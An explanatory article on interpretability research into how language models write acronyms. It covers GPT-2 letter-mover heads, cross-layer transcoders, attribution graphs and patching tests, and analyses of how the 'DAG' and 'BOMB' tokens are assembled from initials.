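In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits*, García-Carrasco and colleagues went through GPT-2 from the last layer to the first and permanently removed each component that made little difference to the prediction of the acronym's third letter. They could remove nearly all the attention heads when they replaced each removed component with its average output, but when they put nothing in its place, they could cut the model by at most about 20% before its accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute the drop partly to the loss of heads outside the circuit that pass on positional information.

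With the other heads' outputs replaced by their averages, two heads and all twelve MLPs predicted 99.9% of third letters correctly, compared with about 90.6% for the full GPT-2. Evidently, some of the removed heads had been making the predictions worse. On average, only 1.6 of the two remaining heads belonged to the original eight-head circuit. The circuit's other heads affect the score, but they aren't needed to predict the third letter.

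The MLPs matter more than the first study suggests. When the researchers allowed the procedure to remove MLPs too, average accuracy fell to 78.6%, even though these models kept more heads. One model with three heads and six MLPs reached 83.6%. The first study patched MLPs one at a time, which can miss a contribution that several MLPs share. It is unknown what the MLPs contribute, but it must vary between prompts, because averaging their outputs would preserve any constant contribution.

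The division into three groups of heads is also somewhat uncertain. Haklay and colleagues tested it by swapping weights between pairs of heads and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, on the assumption that heads with the same function are interchangeable. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how much closer heads are to their own group than to the others. The published grouping scored 0.16, and random ones scored −0.18. An AI system that analysed the same heads produced groupings that averaged around zero over many attempts, but its best one scored 0.30. The published groups are clearly better than chance, but a different division may describe the heads better.

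### When the initial is hidden inside a word

In the 800 prompts, GPT-2 only has to find " Z" and copy it. The task doesn't require linking a word like "Zipper" to its first letter, so the result might have been a special case.

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), by the same group, partly removed this limit. Its new prompts used nouns that are single tokens, as in "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ", where the answer is A. None of the tokens in the name is just the letter A, so the model has to get the letter from what it has learned about " Amp". When the researchers patched each head with activations from a prompt with a different third word, heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 again had most of the effect.

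So the letter movers can also move initials that are hidden inside a word. This fits the probing results, where a linear probe could read a word's first letter at the word's own position. The experiment doesn't show where the A comes from. It could already be in the embedding of " Amp", or earlier layers could derive it before the letter movers act.

The paper's main purpose was to find words on which GPT-2 fails. The researchers started from correct prompts and used an automatic search to replace the third word with a noun that made the model choose the wrong letter. Among 1,000 such failures, words starting with A were about 6 times as common as in the original prompts, and words starting with S about 3 times. García-Carrasco and colleagues traced most of the error to head 10.10, which raised the logit of Q in both cases. They don't explain why it raised Q. They also didn't check whether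 the A was readable at the word, so the fault could lie in the head's copying or in the information it had to copy.

Both follow-up papers cover only the third letter. The vulnerability study leaves out the first two on the grounds that they would add nothing relevant, but GPT-2 relies most on position for the first letter. It is an open question whether start-of-text attention also guides the letter movers across whole-word tokens.

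### Letters that never have to meet

The other limit is that GPT-2 needs to produce only one new letter at a time, so no component has to respond to a combination such as V followed by Z, or keep three letters distinct at one position.

Four letter movers in the circuit write to the same position and their effects on the logits add up, but they all promote the same letter. The GPT-2 results are therefore no evidence for or against a W, a V and a Z each adding to the logit of one token that contains all three.

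The pointer also cannot work when a model writes the whole acronym as one token. When the 18-layer model is choosing "DAG", it has not yet written the D that could direct it to "Analytics" or the A that could direct it to "Group".

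## How does an attribution graph trace the steps to one output token?

If any part of the 18-layer model joins the letters of "DAG", it is most likely an MLP. The GPT-2 studies did not determine what the MLPs contribute. Ameisen and colleagues developed a method that replaces the MLPs with a substitute that is easier to interpret, then calculates how the substitute's parts influence one another on a single prompt.

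### Why not read the neurons?

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. In principle, researchers could trace "DAG" from neuron to neuron, but this is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) adds that neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell which neurons matter on a given prompt.

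Newer work has weakened this case against neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits traced on neurons needed no more units than circuits traced on the features of sparse autoencoders, a common learned alternative to neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders, networks that imitate MLPs with features that are mostly inactive. In late layers, about half of the active features closely matched a single neuron. When neurons were strongly active, they were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features.

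Transcoders were better than neurons at capturing narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and, for about 76% of them, found a transcoder feature that was most active on the phrase itself. They found almost no such neurons. A feature for D followed by A would be similarly narrow, so transcoders are probably still the better tool for acronyms, although the study did not test letters.

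### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that reproduces the outputs of all the model's MLPs. Each of its features belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream there. The activities of the features in layer ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the residual stream vector and E_ℓ is the encoder, a matrix with one row per feature. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

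An ordinary transcoder feature writes only to the MLP output of its own layer. A cross-layer feature also writes to the outputs of all later layers, with a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the result is from the true MLP output y_ℓ:

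L_reconstruction = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

The sparsity loss penalises active features:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

Here a_i is the activity of feature i, d_i is all of its decoder vectors joined into one, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, however strong it is. The penalty therefore trains the transcoder to use few features for each token. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the transcoder could avoid the penalty with tiny activities and huge decoder vectors.

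The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and an average of 88 are active at each token position. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features can write to several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model does build up the signal step by step, the graph doesn't show this.

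### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the transcoder's reconstructions, keep everything else the same, and call the result a replacement model. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the 18-layer model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers sampled these prompts from an open dataset and, to leave out trivial cases, kept only those where the 18-layer model predicts the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

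The test is strict because the replacement model works from its own imperfect activations. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and where the original model was unsure, a small error can change the top token. But two networks can choose the same token for different reasons, so a match doesn't show that they work alike. The 50% doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the transcoder explains, or how likely an attribution graph is to be right. It also isn't an estimate for ordinary text, which contains many easier tokens and many that the model gets wrong.

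For the graphs themselves, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local* replacement model, which they build anew for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. At every layer and token position, they then add an error term to the reconstruction:

error = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

They also freeze the attention patterns at their recorded values. Heads still carry information between positions, but how strongly each head attends to each position is now constant. Finally, they freeze the normalisation factors, which the model uses to rescale the residual stream before passing it to a component.

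The local replacement model reproduces all the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. The replacement is useful because only additions and multiplications by constants remain between one feature's output and another's input, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to the next. The drawback of this simplification is that a graph can show what a head carried from "Digital" but not why the head attended to that word.

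### Nodes and their labels

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Each token of the prompt has an embedding node, and each feature has a node at every position where it is active. Error nodes represent the error terms. Output nodes, at the top of the graph, represent the most likely next tokens. Hanna and Ameisen's version includes enough of these tokens to account for 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

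Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past them.

Features near the two ends of the network are the easiest to label. An *input feature* is active on one token or a group of closely related tokens, such as forms of "digital". These features are common in early layers, and researchers label them from the texts on which they are active. An *output feature* raises the logits of particular tokens and is more common in late layers. Researchers label it "say X", where X describes the tokens it promotes. An underscore stands for unspecified letters, so a "say D_" feature promotes tokens that begin with D.

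Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers label them by combining both kinds of evidence and looking at which other features they connect to. These labels can easily be wrong. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could check the feature against every pair of numbers below 100, but few features of ordinary language can be checked so completely.

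### Edges

The edge from a source node s to a target node t is the source's activity times a weight:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

The weight measures how strongly the source's decoder vectors, after any attention heads have moved and transformed them, point in the direction that the target's encoder reads. If the source is at "Digital" and the target is at the last position, every path between them goes through at least one head. A path through a single head contributes

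attention weight × (decoder vector of s · OV matrix · encoder vector of t)

and w(s→t) is the sum over all paths. Within one position, a path can also run straight along the residual stream, in which case the head's factors drop out. Paths through other features don't count, because those features have their own nodes.

A feature's input before its threshold, h_t, is the sum of its incoming edges:

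h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

Take an invented feature, "say RI_", at the last position of a prompt about a "River Institute", and give it three sources:

| Source feature | Activity | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river", on " River" | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| "institute", on " Institute" | 3 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| "ordinary prose", at the last position | 2 | −0.35 | −0.7 |

The input is 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 2.5. If the threshold is 2, the target feature is active at 2.5. The input would fall below the threshold without either word, to 0.5 without "river" and 1.3 without "institute". Removing either word therefore turns the feature off and lowers its activity by 2.5, which is more than the value of either edge. The threshold makes the feature conjunctive, meaning that it needs both words, even though its input is a plain sum.

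With a threshold of 1, the feature would have the same three edges but stay active without "institute". So edges from two words into one feature don't by themselves show that the feature needs both. To find out, a researcher has to know the threshold or remove the words one at a time.

Output nodes have no threshold, and their incoming edges add up to the token's logit, which Hanna and Ameisen measure relative to the average logit of the vocabulary. A direct edge from a letter feature to an output node therefore shows how much that feature directly contributes to the logit.

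A single backward pass through the model, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives all the edges into one target. Hanna and Ameisen limit each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. They report that a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model they studied and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes that most influence the output.

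An edge's share of its target's input is its absolute value divided by the total of the absolute values of all edges into that target. In the invented example, the total is 3.9, so "river" provides 51% of the target's input, "institute" 31% and "ordinary prose" 18%. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If "say RI_" provides 40% of the input to the output node, the path from "river" through "say RI_" has a strength of 0.51 × 0.40 ≈ 0.20.

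A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If P is the matrix of shares, paths of one step, two steps and so on add up to

P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph has several output nodes, the researchers weight them by their probabilities. They then keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, and the edges among them that account for 98% of what remains. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that strongly suppresses the answer can also survive.

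Pruning the graph this way typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the 80% setting leaves 55 nodes and a 95% setting leaves 236. Ameisen and colleagues also calculate a completeness score, roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining graph accounts for. The score is 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger. They chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable, so a feature missing from a published graph may still have been active.

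### Supernodes

Several of the remaining nodes often do nearly the same thing. In the "DAG" prompt, for example, three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues combine them into one supernode, shown as a single box in their simplified diagrams.

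The researchers group features by hand. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique that reduces the manual work.

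Each box in these diagrams therefore partly reflects a judgement about which features belong together for one prompt. The same features might belong in different groups on another prompt, where the meaning of "digital" matters rather than its first letter.

### Testing a graph with constrained patching

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its implications for the original model are hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues test them by changing the activity of a supernode and running the original model.

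A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and the researchers have to choose a range of them. Suppose a feature belongs to layer 3 and the range ends at layer 6. The researchers take the MLP outputs of layers 3 to 6 from the normal run and adjust each one:

new output at layer ℓ = y_ℓ + (M − 1) · a · d_ℓ

where a is the feature's normal activity, d_ℓ is its decoder vector for that layer, and M is the factor by which they multiply the activity. M = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and M = −1 reverses it. They hold the four MLP outputs at these values and let the MLPs from layer 7 onwards respond freely, with attention patterns still frozen. This is constrained patching.

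Holding the MLP outputs fixed within the range of layers prevents double counting. If the model ran normally while the feature's change was added at each layer, the change at layer 4 might already alter the MLP output at layer 5, and adding the feature's own layer-5 contribution could then count the same effect twice. Holding the outputs fixed also blocks real knock-on effects inside the range, so the choice of range affects the result. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features within the range and includes these effects, but errors can build up with each recalculation.

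If feature A has an edge to feature B, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the edge is calculated from the same decoder vectors, frozen attention and encoder that the intervention acts through. That result alone is therefore not strong evidence that the graph is right. A better test is whether a later feature C and the output token also change as the graph predicts.

The researchers also make choices that enlarge the effects, so the direction of an effect is more informative than its size. Setting features to zero is often too weak to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so they set M to −1 for the acronym prompt. For each supernode, they report the range that lowers the answer's logit most.

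In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean both ranked the pairs in the same order. The test changed only the feature's own layer and the next two. The graphs predicted effects many layers later much less accurately.

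### Open tools

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that computes and displays attribution graphs and runs interventions. As a test, they repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They multiplied the Texas features by −4, set California features to 10 times their activity on a prompt about Oakland, and applied constrained patching to layers 16 to 21. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. The result supports the idea that the model identifies the state before its capital, although the multipliers pushed the features far outside their normal range.

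The library needs a ready-made transcoder for each model. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library has cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B. For Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models up to 27 billion, it has only ordinary transcoders, one per layer. The page's example command uses an acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IAS". Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, lets people make graphs in a browser. For Qwen3-1.7B, its graphs can also include attention nodes, which show why information moved from one position to another.

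*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training new cross-layer transcoders, tested on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B. Training about a million features for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. The library passes its transcoders to circuit-tracer, which calculates the attribution graphs.

Neither library comes with transcoders for the 18-layer model or Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers outside Anthropic can't reproduce the "DAG" graph. They can still test the acronym findings on other models.

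## How are several letters joined into one output token?

The 18-layer model gives "DAG" a probability of 99.2% as the continuation of "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Ameisen and colleagues traced this answer with an attribution graph, then tested the graph by suppressing parts of it in the model.

### The Caps Lock token

The model's tokenizer often represents capitals with a special Caps Lock token followed by lower-case tokens. It splits "(NDAG" into an opening bracket, Caps Lock, "n" and "dag". The prompt stops after the "n", so the answer is the single token "dag".

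The model therefore has to settle all three initials at once, at the position of the N.

Because of the Caps Lock token, the acronym also shares the lower-case token "dag" with ordinary text. In Dutch and Swedish, "dag" means "day", and it is the end of "Riksdag", Sweden's parliament. The N is the same "n" that begins many ordinary words. The model can recognise the acronym only from the Caps Lock token and the surrounding text.

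### Three paths to one token

The graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter.

1. Features for the words "digital", "analytics" and "group" are active at those words.
2. They activate features at the last position that promote each word's initial in roughly the right place: "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G".
3. "Say D_" and "say _A" feed "say DA_", which promotes tokens containing D followed by A.
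4. "Say DA_" and "say _G" feed "say DAG", which raises the logit of "dag".

Nearly all the word features are in layer 1, this model's first layer with an MLP. The "say D_" features first appear in layer 11, and those for A and G in layer 13. The "say DA_" features are in layer 15, and "say DAG" is in layer 16.

The layers between 1 and 11 may also contribute, because a cross-layer "digital" feature in layer 1 may represent work the model does gradually at the position of "Digital".

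Attention heads carry the information from the words to the last position. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the heads write into a part of the residual stream that MLPs at that position then amplify. Before this amplification, the process resembles what GPT-2's letter mover heads do, except that three letters arrive together.

Some of the information bypasses the MLPs at the last position. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the logit of "dag". For the word groups, this edge represents information that attention heads move to the last position and that affects the logit without passing through any later feature. "Digital" can therefore make "dag" more likely even if no "say D_" feature is active.

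The letters are useful only if the model is going to write an acronym, and the graph also contains features for writing one. One is active on the first one or two letters of an unfinished acronym after an opening bracket, whatever the letters are. Others are active on an N at the start of an acronym. Both kinds have positive edges to the logit.

"National" has very little measured influence. Its feature provides about 1% of the input to "say DAG" and isn't among the listed inputs to the "say DA_" feature examined below. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" matters mainly by influencing where the heads attend, which their method doesn't measure because it freezes attention. This is plausible because in GPT-2 the last written letter helps the heads find the next word, and the N could similarly help them find the word after "National". That would account for "Digital", but not, by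 itself, for how the heads find "Analytics" and "Group".

The graph doesn't show how the model orders the letters either. By the time "say D_" and "say _A" are active, the model has somehow marked the D as coming before the A. The attention heads might use different cues to attend to each word, or they might copy position information along with the letter. It is hard to tell which happens because the attention patterns are frozen in the graph.

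### From a word to its initial

The three features in the "Digital" supernode play the same role here because they all promote the initial D, although one of them is also active on related words such as "digitize". They provide about 10%, 5% and 2% of the input to one of the "say DA_" features, so a researcher who suppressed only the weakest might wrongly conclude that the word "Digital" hardly matters.

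None of the three is a feature for "starts with D". The paths in the simplified graph go directly from features for the word to features for saying its initial, so the change from word to letter happens along the edges between them, which include the attention heads. This fits the probing results, which suggested that a head can copy an initial directly from the word's position.

### Where the letters meet

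The edge weights in the full graph suggest a less orderly process than the one in the simplified diagram, where initials form a pair and the pair becomes a triple. The table adds up the weights that Ameisen and colleagues published for two features, one from the "say DA_" group and one for "say DAG". Each figure is a share of the feature's total input, with negative edges subtracted. The table omits some minor inputs.

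| Source | "say DA_" (layer 15) | "say DAG" (layer 16) |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" word features | 16% | 5% |
| "Analytics" word features | 25% | 8% |
| "Group" word features | −1% | 4% |
| "say D_" | 11% | 10% |
| "say _A" | 4% | 7% |
| "say _G" | none listed | 9% |
| "say DA_" | – | 10% |
| Acronym and N features | 17% | −6% |
| Error nodes | 10% | 9% |

The "say DA_" feature gets about 41% of its input directly from the two words and only about 15% indirectly, through features for their initials.

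"Say DAG" gets about a quarter of its input from the single-letter features, divided fairly evenly among D, A and G, and only 10% from "say DA_". The pair is therefore one more source of input alongside the separate letters, and the model doesn't simply build the pair and then attach the G.

The strongest single edge into "say DAG" is negative, so the other inputs have to outweigh it. It comes from a feature for "n at the start of a word", which accounts for −15% and makes the total for the acronym and N features negative. This feature is active here because the N is an ordinary "n" token. Few words begin with "ndag", so the model may have learned to suppress "dag" after an "n" at the start of a word.

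In its text samples, the "say DA_" feature is strongly active partway through acronyms such as SEDA, JPDA and ISDA. The samples with weaker activity include EDDS, which has a D but no A, and CCGA, which has an A but no D. The feature seems to respond more strongly to the pair without strictly requiring it, so it is only partly conjunctive.

The "say DAG" feature appears to be a general feature for writing the token "dag", whatever the token means, and has little to do with acronyms. The samples that activate it most strongly include the Dutch surname Mesdag, a graphite coating called Aquadag and a line of Turkish. The feature promotes "dag" most, followed by "dog" and "nog".

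That makes "say DAG" the closest thing in the graph to a representation of the whole answer. But a word-level representation, as defined here, should resemble what the model computes when it reads the word. "Say DAG" is active just before the model outputs the token, and the published analysis doesn't compare it with the model's activity on reading "DAG". So "say DAG" isn't good evidence that the model represents the acronym as a word.

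### Is a joining step necessary?

In the same paper, Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model needs intermediate features to add numbers, which is a useful contrast with spelling.

A feature sums its inputs and then applies a threshold. Suppose its input is one amount for the first item, f(x), plus another for the second, g(y):

h(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)

For any two pairs, it follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

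A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But if both of these inputs exceed the feature's threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must exceed it too, although neither sums to 5. So no feature can recognise "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers, and the model first needs features for particular combinations of numbers.

A feature for "dag" has no such problem, because only one letter fits each place. Suppose the D, the A and the G each contribute 1 to its input and the threshold is 2.5. The feature is then active only if all three letters are present, so it doesn't need "say DA_". The output doesn't need a threshold either, since the separate effects of the letters can be enough to select "dag".

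So the pair features aren't logically necessary, but they might make the model more confident. If each letter acts separately, the D and the A raise the score of "dam" as much as that of "dag", whereas a feature that needs all three letters can raise the score of only "dag".

The pair features might also be partly a product of the transcoder's training. The sparsity penalty is lower for one feature that represents a common pair than for two that represent its letters. A transcoder could therefore learn "say DA_" even if the model's own MLPs only added separate effects for D and A. Something similar may have happened with arithmetic. In a joint review of circuit-tracing work by several organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen note that other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers in a helix-like form, while attribution graphs of the same task contain features for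 particular combinations of inputs.

### Suppressing the words

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set all the features in a supernode to minus their normal activity and ran the 18-layer model with attention frozen. When they did this to "Group", the "say _G" and "say DAG" features fell to zero, while the other groups kept between 66% and 105% of their activity. The model's answers changed as follows:

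| Answer | Probability with "Group" suppressed |
|---|---|
| ADA | 85% |
| DAM | 4% |
| DAN | 3% |
| DA | 2% |
| DAQ | 1% |
| DAG | 1% |

The best comparison is between "DAG" and "DAQ", which differ only in the last letter. The model normally assigns "DAG" more than 100 times the probability of "DAQ", but the two are about equally probable when "Group" is suppressed. The intervention removed G's advantage and left "DA" mostly intact, as one would expect if the G has its own path.

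The new top token, "ADA", is more surprising. It contains the D and the A in the right order but starts with another A, so with the N already in the prompt it produces "NADA". The "say DA_" feature may explain this, because it promotes "da" within a token without fixing its position. The token it promotes most is "ada", and "dag" is only tenth. One of the "say D_" features has a similarly loose label, "say D_ or _D". These rough preferences are enough to select "DAG" when all three words are active, but not to keep the D first once the support for the G is gone.

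Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed the other words, and each time the features for the suppressed word's initial became less active. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", so this group depends on both words.

These falls are weaker evidence for the graph than the change in the output is, because a direct edge almost guarantees them. Both words also have strong direct edges to "say DA_", so the fall in that group doesn't show that their influence goes through "say D_" and "say _A".

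Suppressing the intermediate features "say _A" and "say DA_" had much less effect, with neither changing the logit of "dag" more than slightly at a factor of −1. Ameisen and colleagues give two reasons for the weak result with "say _A". The group contains only one feature, while "say D_" has six, and it influences the logit indirectly, through "say DA_". At a factor of −5, suppressing "say _A" did affect the logit.

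The explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the joining step less well supported than the word paths. If the model relied heavily on "say DA_" to reach the answer, reversing it should have had a larger effect. The edge weights suggest that the separate letters can reach "say DAG" and the logit by other routes, which would help explain the weak effect.

The tests also can't show whether the letters' effects add up, because Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time. A better test would be to suppress "Digital" and "Analytics" separately and then together, and compare how much the logit of "dag" falls each time.

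### Where the late features act

Another experiment examined which layers matter for "Analytics". In the graph, this word affects the answer mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", all in layer 13 or later. The graph therefore predicts in which layers suppressing "Analytics" should work best.

Ameisen and colleagues set each "Analytics" feature in turn to −10 times its normal activity. They patched a range of layers starting at layer 1 and varied where the range ended. If it ends before layer 13, the later features can still respond to the loss of the A. If it extends past those features, constrained patching prevents them from responding, so only the more direct effects remain.

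The effect on the logit was predicted to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended towards the last layer. The interventions were indeed most effective when the range ended before the layers with these output features. So MLPs in the last third of the network carry much of the word's influence on the answer.

The experiment doesn't show that the late MLPs join the letters. Its results would be much the same if the late MLPs only amplified the A. "Say _A", which handles a single letter, is in the same part of the network as "say DA_" and "say DAG".

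### How much runs in parallel

The model processes the three initials separately through most of its layers. Each initial has its own word features and its own route through the attention heads, and no published feature combines them before layer 15. Suppressing the "Group" features preserves most of the activity for the other letters, which is good causal evidence that the paths are largely independent.

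The letters join only in part, and the model doesn't seem to pass everything through one final "DAG" feature. "Say DA_" and "say DAG" respond to combinations of letters, but the single letters also contribute directly to the output. "Say DAG" provides about 5% of the total input to the "dag" output node, and the "say DA_" feature in the table provides about 4%. These small shares could still matter, because much of the remaining input may raise the logits of all acronym-like tokens equally.

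Most likely, then, some features combine letters, while the effects of separate letters also add up. The evidence for the separate effects is stronger, because the joint features could partly result from how the transcoder was trained, and suppressing "say DA_" changed little.

### Other acronyms and other models

This account is based on one prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. The graph for "DAG" can't show whether the model handles a rare combination such as "DGA" the same way, or what it does when the answer takes two tokens.

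The other acronym that Ameisen and colleagues traced, "SG" after "(IA", is also a single token and has two letters. They used it to show the effects of pruning and did not describe the steps that produce it or report interventions on it.

No one seems to have published a replication of the acronym result on another model, but researchers have applied the method to other tasks. Hanna and colleagues repeated the state-capital experiment in Gemma-2 2B. They also found separate features for a Spanish sentence's language and its meaning, and when they suppressed the Spanish features, the model continued the sentence in English. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used cross-layer transcoders to study how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another. The results supported the method, but also hinted that a transcoder may break a mechanism into different parts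 than the model does, a doubt that also applies to "say DA_".

Open tools make a replication fairly easy to attempt. By the time Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen wrote their review, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. But the acronym prompt that Hanna and colleagues use as an example for their library ends in "(IAS". Only the G is missing, so the model has no letters to join. A useful replication would need a prompt whose answer is two or more letters in a single token. It could also use several fictional names with the same initials, to check whether the same "say DA_" features are active when the words share only their first letters.

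## Can a model spell a word that it has not yet represented?

The graph for "DAG" contains features for a pair of letters and for the whole token, although suppressing the pair features had little effect. Lindsey and colleagues studied a case that seems to involve even fewer intermediate steps between the initials and the output. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block", and it wrote "BOMB". They conclude from the attribution graph that the model did not represent the word internally before writing it; the model recognised the subject only later.

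### Four initials in parallel

Some features in the graph represent the task. Lindsey and colleagues group them as "first letter", "names → acronyms" and "putting letters together". Together with the features for a word, these task features activate features that promote the word's first letter, so "Babies" leads to "say B_". The model does this for all the words in parallel, in the same pass.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the results are "never combined in the model's internal representations". Each result separately raises the logits of tokens that fit it, and "BOMB" gets the highest logit because several of these effects coincide. They call this constructive interference.

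Lindsey and colleagues' diagram is less clear-cut than that, because besides groups for single letters it has three whose labels contain two letters: "say BO_", "say _OM_" and "say B_M_". These look much like "say DA_" in the other model.

The pair labels don't prove that the model joined letters, because an output feature's label describes the tokens it promotes, not what activates it. A feature that responds only to the O of "Outlive" could still promote mainly tokens that start with "bo". But the labels make it hard to accept that "never combined" is true of every pair of letters. The safer reading is that no group in the graph represents the whole word. That is evidence against the idea that the model represents the word before writing it, but it doesn't settle whether some features join two letters or every letter acts separately.

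### The last B

Lindsey and colleagues were surprised that the group for the B of "Block" does not contribute positively to the "BOMB" output. They connect this with the model's mistakes. The model almost always gets "BOM" right, but it has about a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO", "BOMH" or "BOMOB". "BOMBO" and "BOMOB" use only the initials of the four words, each with an extra O. The H in "BOMH" is not one of those initials.

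If "Block" doesn't help, the model must get the final B another way, possibly from its vocabulary. Few tokens start with "bom", and "bomb" is probably the most common of them, so the first three letters might be nearly enough to select it. Researchers could check this with two lists of words whose initials spell "LAMB" and "LAMP". A model that gets both right must be using the fourth word. Lindsey and colleagues report no interventions on the letter groups, so it isn't known how much each of the four words matters.

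Lindsey and colleagues describe "BOMB" as the model's first output token, which means that the model produced all four letters in one step, with none of them already in the input. But the errors "BOMH" and "BOMOB" are very unlikely to be single tokens, so in those cases the model probably wrote a shorter token such as "BOM" and chose the rest in a later pass. "BOMBO" could be the correct token followed by a stray O. The 10% therefore includes errors from different steps, so it isn't the probability that the first token was wrong.

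A weak final B would matter most in the choice between "BOM" and "BOMB". Both start with the same three letters, so support for those letters favours neither.

### How separate letters can select a word

Some invented arithmetic shows that a model could manage without any joining feature. Suppose each correctly placed letter adds 3 to a token's logit, and the only candidates are "DAG", "DAN", "DOG" and "TAG". "DAG" scores 9 and each of the others scores 6. The probability of "DAG" is then

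e⁹ / (e⁹ + 3e⁶) ≈ 87%

Now add a conjunctive feature that is active only if all three letters are present, and let it add 4 to the logit of "DAG". The score rises to 13, and the probability to

e¹³ / (e¹³ + 3e⁶) ≈ 99.7%

A feature for just D followed by A would help less, because it would also raise "DAN". If it added 4 points to both tokens, "DAG" would score 13 and "DAN" would score 10, giving "DAG" a probability of about 95%.

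You can't tell from a model's confidence whether it joined the letters. The 18-layer model gave "DAG" 99.2%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku made a mistake about 10% of the time, which is roughly the difference that a conjunctive feature makes in the example. But if each letter in the example added 6 instead of 3, "DAG" would get 99.3% without a conjunctive feature.

### A test for joining

Removing letters can, in principle, reveal it. This table gives the logit of "DAG" for each combination of letters, using the same invented numbers.

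| Letters present | Separate letters only | With a feature for D and A | With a feature for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D and A | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| D and G, or A and G | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D, A and G | 9 | 13 | 13 |

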